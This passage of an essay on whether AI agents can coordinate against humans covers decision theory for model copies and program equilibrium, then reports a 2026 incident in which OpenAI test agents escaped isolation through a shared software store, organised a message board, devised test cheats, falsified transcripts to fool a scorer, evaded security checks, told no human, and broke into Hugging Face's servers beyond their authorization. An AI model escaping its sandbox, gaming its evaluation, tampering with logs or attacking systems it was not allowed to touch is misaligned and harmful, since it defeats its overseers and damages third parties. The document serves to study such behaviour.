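Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how good the results are likely to be, given that one has chosen it. A copy that finds itself staying silent has evidence that the other copy will do so too. If the copies choose alike with probability q, whichever choice each makes, then silence is worth 3q and reporting is worth

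q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q.

Silence is therefore better if q is more than two-thirds.

Given the same input, copies of an LLM calculate the same probabilities for the next word, but each usually then picks a word at random according to those probabilities, so copies can choose differently. If the model stays silent 95 per cent of the time in this situation, two copies will choose alike with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.9. If it stays silent half the time, they will choose alike only half the time.

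The evidential theorist's advice also depends on what a copy knows about itself. Suppose it thinks the model is equally likely to stay silent 95 per cent of the time or 5 per cent of the time. Its own choice is then strong evidence about the model, and so about the other copy's choice. Silence is worth about 2.7 points and reporting about 1.3. But if the copy already knows that the figure is 95 per cent, its own random choice gives it no further evidence about the other copy's. Reporting is then worth one point more than silence, even by the evidential theorist's standard.

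Evidential theorists can point out that two copies that both stay silent earn 3 points each, while two that follow causal theory earn 1 each. In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, replied to a similar argument about a related puzzle. He said that the riches in that puzzle were reserved for irrational people, so failing to get rich was no sign of irrationality.

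People can also reach the cooperative answer through team reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who reasons this way asks what would be best for the group, rather than what is best for one person given what the others do. A copy that reasoned this way would stay silent.

None of these theories predicts what a particular LLM will do, because that depends on what it learned in training. Copies that make the same choice may still not cooperate, since two copies that follow causal decision theory will both report.

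### A program that reads its partner

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way for programs to cooperate that doesn't depend on decision theory. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two programmers who each submit a program to a computer, which runs both to decide how each programmer will act. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that other programs can read. Both programmers submit this one:

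IF my program = the other player's program, THEN cooperate; ELSE defect.

The program compares the two texts character by character. It doesn't need to predict what the other program will do, so the two never get stuck in a loop of predicting each other.

In the code-review example, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means reporting. If both players use the program, the texts match and each player earns 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program reports. The player who switched then earns 1 point by reporting or 0 by staying silent, which is less than the 3 points from not switching. Tennenholtz proves that this works for every prisoner's dilemma, even one played only once, whereas the pricing programs needed many periods to learn how to respond to each other.

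Tennenholtz also extends the result to games with more players, in which identical programs can do different jobs. The shared text lists a part for every player, and each program uses its player number to find its own. If one player's program doesn't match, the others minimize that player's payoff. The programs can therefore sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

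Such a program provides two of the benefits of a pact by dividing the work and making cheating unprofitable. But it guards only against players who switch one at a time, and it can't help a partner who fails in a way the programmer didn't foresee.

A defender of the shared-intention version could reply that the programmers have the pact, since they would normally have to agree on a text or copy it from the same place to submit identical ones. This is fair for Tennenholtz's players, but a company that installs the same model on thousands of machines gives them the same text without intending any pact. The proof also doesn't show that cooperation will happen. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching alone.

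### Where sameness fails

Agents at work rarely receive identical inputs. One copy may have read a warning the other hasn't, or have a different memory file. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers depended heavily on the reasoning it had just written, so copies can reach different conclusions even from the same evidence. Each difference tends to lower q, and an evidential reasoner has no reason to stay silent once q falls below two-thirds.

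Differences between versions are a particular problem for Tennenholtz's program. If one programmer adds a single space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. *Loebian cooperation version 2* describes a program that avoids this by using a proof checker to cooperate with any similar enough implementation of the same algorithm, whatever its coding style or comments. This may be practical for short programs, but nobody knows how to prove this kind of similarity for an LLM, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers.

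Impostors can also deceive agents that rely on being copies. Tennenholtz's computer shows each program the other's real text, but an LLM agent usually has to trust what another agent says it is. An outsider that falsely claimed to be a copy, then reported the agent that trusted it, would earn 4 points and leave that agent with none. Sending the right text wouldn't prove that the sender was a copy, because it might be running something else. A model can even be wrong about its own identity, as Gemini was when Smith and colleagues told it that it was Qwen. Operators could also pose as copies to test whether their agents would join in a breach.

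### Whether coordination against people needs a shared intention

Not all coordination against humans requires shared intentions. The GPT-4 pricing agents overcharged simulated customers though they could not plan together, and two copies of one system can defy their developers by covering for each other without communicating.

The members of an organised group needn't share its aim either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student who doesn't care about the space race but works on rockets because the government, which wants to win it, is paying for the research. Similarly, one AI agent could divide a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks and give each to a different agent. Only the agent in charge would need to know the plan. Bratman's account doesn't cover such groups. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) limits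 it to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it includes people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor.

The shared-intention version is more plausible for long projects among equals, where agents have to renegotiate the plan when something goes wrong. Butterfill's shared goals can coordinate the agents' immediate actions but aren't meant to coordinate planning or bargaining, for which agents need something that functions like Bratman's shared intentions.

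But LLM agents that can exchange messages may be able to supply this themselves. They can write down a plan, divide the work and revise the plan when part of it fails. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gave one another roles and vetoed proposals. The objection that such agents don't really intend anything because they aren't conscious is an argument for the conscious-mind version.

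Stopping agents from communicating won't prevent copies of one model from making the same choice. Using different models to check one another would make matching choices less likely, but agents that can communicate could still agree on a plan.

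## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by coordinating AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI began a security test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each running in its own sealed environment. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online.

Two detailed accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and how they reasoned about it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts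 of the agents' work, including each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say they marked every place where it removed something important to their conclusions.

### How isolated agents found one another

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent gets one program and one flaw, and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Many tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow an attack. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

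The agents could all install software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that others were using the store too. It worked out how to leave a message there and asked for ideas. Other agents soon found the message. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its chain of thought. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages, and by the end of 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

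Agents had done this before. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May needed a missing file and left a request for it in the store, where other agents found it and began leaving their own notes. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed it and investigators discovered that agents had taken control of it. The tests resumed two days later with a rebuilt store.

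About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test. Their similarity may have helped the agents coordinate. The first message was only a few words long and would have been hard for an outsider to understand, but agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

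### From cheating on a test to attacking a company

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They could have submitted the calculated flags and earned perfect scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they set out to fool the scorer.

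On 9 July the agent that had founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main organiser of the cheating research and divided hundreds of agents among three projects: swapping the programs for easier ones, falsifying the agents' transcripts, and interfering with the scoring.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make the site's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of other agents left their projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues found that the participants included over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the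 attack began.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July. It announced the connection the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

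### A false belief that organised the work

The agents' mistake about the scorer is the best evidence that they had beliefs in the functional sense. If a scorer had been reading the transcripts, that could have explained their behaviour, but none was, so the explanation has to be something in the agents.

The mistake affected almost everything the agents did together. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. Some warned newcomers not to look at their flags. The chief organiser was poisoned, and it put more effort than most into finding ways to alter transcripts. With a more accurate belief, the agents would probably have submitted their flags and stopped on the first night.

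Other beliefs changed in response to evidence. The agents' environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and the agents wanted to know why, because a restart might load one of their easier programs. One agent suggested that a memory shortage was the cause, but the idea lost support after others reported restarts when little memory was in use. Another agent predicted when the next restarts would come, based on very little data, and the others quickly pointed out that it had been wrong. The chief organiser hoped that Hugging Face's machines might also be running the programs the agents had to attack, and sent agents to find out. They found no connection, and the organiser then seems to have lost interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

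The belief about the scorer was harder to test because an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never tell the others how it had scored. Some agents tried to get around this by leaving behind scripts that would report the scorer's actions to the board. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues do not report that the agents ever discovered their mistake.

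A stronger test would be to change the model's belief. For example, researchers could tell some copies of the model that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether those copies submitted the calculated flags. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so they had only the record of what it had done.

The incident is consistent with the functional-belief version of the claim, because the agents had beliefs in that sense. But it makes that version much less reassuring. Within hours, the agents formed the beliefs they needed from a published paper and one another's messages, and even a false belief was enough to organise hundreds of them.

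### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the busiest hour for joining. The model tagged every motive it found in each agent's reasoning, so most agents had several tags.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
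| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers warn that some of these tags may be wrong because they had no time to check them in detail. The large gap between the first two motives and the last therefore matters more than the exact numbers.

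Early accounts gave a simpler motive. Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* said the models had broken in to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report likewise says that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that only about 30 per cent of the 100 agents were mainly after solutions or transcripts, while about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. The two motives often overlapped, since a transcript of an earlier run might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. In either case, breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal, a means of passing the test. None of the tags records hostility towards people or a wish to escape from them.

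This counts against the independent-goal version, but less decisively than it first seems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They were assigned to attack a program through a particular flaw, but they pursued a passing score by any means they could find. Like the program that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its boat race, they may have learned to pursue the measure rather than what it was supposed to measure. A defender of the independent-goal version could say that nobody gave them that goal, but it still came from a test and rewards that people set. If that makes a goal independent, any flaw in training can produce one.

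Helping other agents is a better candidate for a goal of the agents' own. One agent noted in its chain of thought that the task didn't instruct agents to help each other. Agents routinely shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some spent their last hours of work passing on what they knew. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, the temptation that could have stopped the three agents on the imaginary cluster from cooperating.

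It is hard to know how much this willingness to help contributed to the attack. Only 21 of the 100 agents were tagged for it, and nearly all of them also had a reason to join that came from the test. But some of the group's research would have been impossible without agents that risked their own scores for it. The incident therefore shows that agents can act against people without a goal hostile to them, but not that agents with no goals beyond their assignments would have got as far.

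### Roles, vetoes and sacrifices

The transcripts show that OpenAI started the agents as separate runs, with nobody in charge of the group, and that the agents organised themselves afterwards. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted an outsider who asked whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking, or whether its values had drifted apart from those of its subagents. The outsider assumed that there was a chain of command.

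During its active periods, the chief organiser sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often split them up and passed parts to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the chief organiser. Other agents took over as coordinators during the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work into "lanes".

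The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could own a file, place a hold on it to stop others from changing it, or veto a proposal. In one case, the agent that owned an important file went silent just as the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

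Such rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, which was too little time for any of them to reply. Another found that something had changed a shared repository despite the agent's hold.

Impersonation was also a problem, because the agents could identify each other only by the names they used. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. The agents responded by adopting digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

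In the most striking cases, agents gave up their own chances. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent tried them, so recruiters looked for volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One agent promised to disable the program it had to attack, to see whether an easier one would replace it, but then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment, arguing that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that it carried out the experiment.

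Gilbert thinks a joint commitment entitles people to rebuke one another, and this exchange resembles such a rebuke. But commitment to the group had limits. The agent that invented the reporting scripts prepared one, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own score too high.

Small teams on the board nearly met Bratman's conditions for a shared intention. Their members intended a joint result, adjusted their plans to fit together, and kept those plans where every member could read them. They may have lacked strict common knowledge, because agents read the board at different times and forgot recent events if their environment restarted.

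It is less clear that all 700 attackers shared an intention. Only a quarter of the 100 agents in the motive analysis were tagged as having an assignment. Many seem to have read that an attack was under way, expected others to continue it, and picked a part that needed doing. Butterfill's less demanding conditions for a shared goal fit them better. A defender of the shared-intention version can reasonably say that the attack depended on the teams that had joint plans. If so, agents that started with no plan, no introductions and no permission to talk took about two days to develop what that version requires.

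### What the agents knew about the rules

The agents' coordination was aimed against humans, by the standard set out earlier for agents that disable their operators' controls. They deliberately bypassed the isolation OpenAI had imposed and broke into another company's systems, though only to pass a test.

Many of them knew they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often expressed this kind of awareness, but they checked for it in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say what share of the 700 did. They saw no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

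Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though there were exceptions. One agent realised that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another discovered that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but it kept exploring with stolen credentials.

The agents' rules also stopped one plan. An agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and it considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It wondered whether this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning an attempt to trick a person into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to be the one that had found the exposed credentials and first made Hugging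 Face's servers disclose private data, so it had been willing to break into a company but objected to deceiving a person.

None of the agents told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some of these decided that reporting the problem was not their task. Others concluded that they had no way to reach anyone, but did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

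The agents mostly tried to conceal their actions from software. At least 20 per cent showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 agents succeeded in making the record of a command differ from what had really happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and that reasoning was weak. The clearest examples include an agent that gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

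The agents therefore did not behave much like conspirators against humanity. They rarely considered people at all, either as enemies or as a source of help. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a group that never thinks of informing its operators is no easier to stop than one that decides not to.

### How OpenAI explains the behaviour

OpenAI traces the incident to three things the agents had learned in training, which impossible tasks and long running times then brought out together.

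The first was cheating. In one training task, an agent had to write a post on a test website so that the page showed a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent searched its environment until it gained control of the underlying computer, changed the time from there, and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased during runs that produced the main model.

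OpenAI had also trained the model to be unusually persistent. Agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to join the message board. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

Third, they had learned to work with other agents. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found notes left by others in shared systems, guessed that other agents were present, and began to exchange information. OpenAI thinks they were generalising from tasks where collaboration was useful. During one training run, the overall rate of this unauthorised contact stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

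This account is plausible, and the training records give it more support than a guess made after the event would have. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", as its report does. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm the explanation, because their independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Their report also makes the incident look less exceptional. Several OpenAI researchers told them that these models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and people have reported similar boards among other companies' agents.

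If OpenAI is right, the agents' tendencies to look for peers and break into systems came from the model's own learning, not from a rule or prompt. That is roughly what it takes for a goal to be a machine's own. Samuel could still trace the tendencies back to rewards that people had chosen. Both descriptions are true in this case, but neither would have helped OpenAI's staff foresee the attack, because they had not noticed what the model was learning from those rewards.

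The tendencies also depended heavily on circumstances. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Such a large drop supports Boudry's view that these systems lack drives that persist in every context. Yet the conditions that brought out the behaviour lasted for days, long enough for the agents to do the damage.

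### What the transcripts can and cannot establish

Nearly everything known about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. A model, like a person, can give reasons that aren't what drives its behaviour. Deliberate deception is unlikely here, because the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and they made little effort to disguise it. But even an honest chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the agent.

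A test reported by the security company Check Point suggests that agents' logs can omit the influence of peers. Violations rose from 44 to 98 per cent when eight teammates reversed course, yet no agent mentioned the teammates in its log. The result comes from a vendor and the teammates were scripted, so it may not apply to a board of real agents. If it does, the motive tags understate how much the agents influenced one another. An agent that joined because hundreds of others had joined might have written only about the scorer.

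The other weakness is that an AI model did much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described the harmful change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues worry that the model made the agents seem more honest, or their teamwork more impressive, than was true. They noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

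The agents' actions are much more certain than their motives. The researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that wrote them. Hugging Face also detected the break-in independently, and it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. Even if every motive tag turned out to be wrong, hundreds of agents would still have divided up an attack on a company that nobody had told them to attack.

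### Whether the agents believed or intended anything

A follower of Searle would deny that the agents believed anything about the scorer or intended to deceive it, because their messages had only derived intentionality. Nothing in the transcripts can refute this. But if the agents had no conscious beliefs or desires, then machines without them have already coordinated against humans, which contradicts the conscious-mind version. If the agents did have them, that version could still be true, but today's machines already meet its requirement. The follower of Searle can avoid this only by saying that the agents did not really turn on anyone, which would not protect another company from a similar attack.

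Another way to deny that the agents were sincere is to say that they were role-playing. Their excited chains of thought and talk of sacrifice could have come from stories and forum posts about hackers, and one agent asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. Role-play may well explain the agents' tone, but it explains their work less well, because the work depended on technical results that no story could have supplied and that other agents checked and corrected.

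Some agents on OpenAI's board let what they professed change their work, which is what Astral Codex Ten had looked for on Moltbook. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash it permanently and said it would report back, but it never did. Its transcript ends just after the attempt. The agents that made such sacrifices usually had little budget left or believed they were already poisoned, so they thought they were giving up little. Even so, they acted on what they said about the group. If they were playing parts, the parts determined what they did, so their next moves would have been no harder to predict.

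The claim that the agents had no intentions is more persuasive for the group than for individual agents. The 700 attackers had no single mind, and many knew little about what the others were doing. The agent that founded the board thought the others had discovered messaging at the same time as it had, but they were answering its message.
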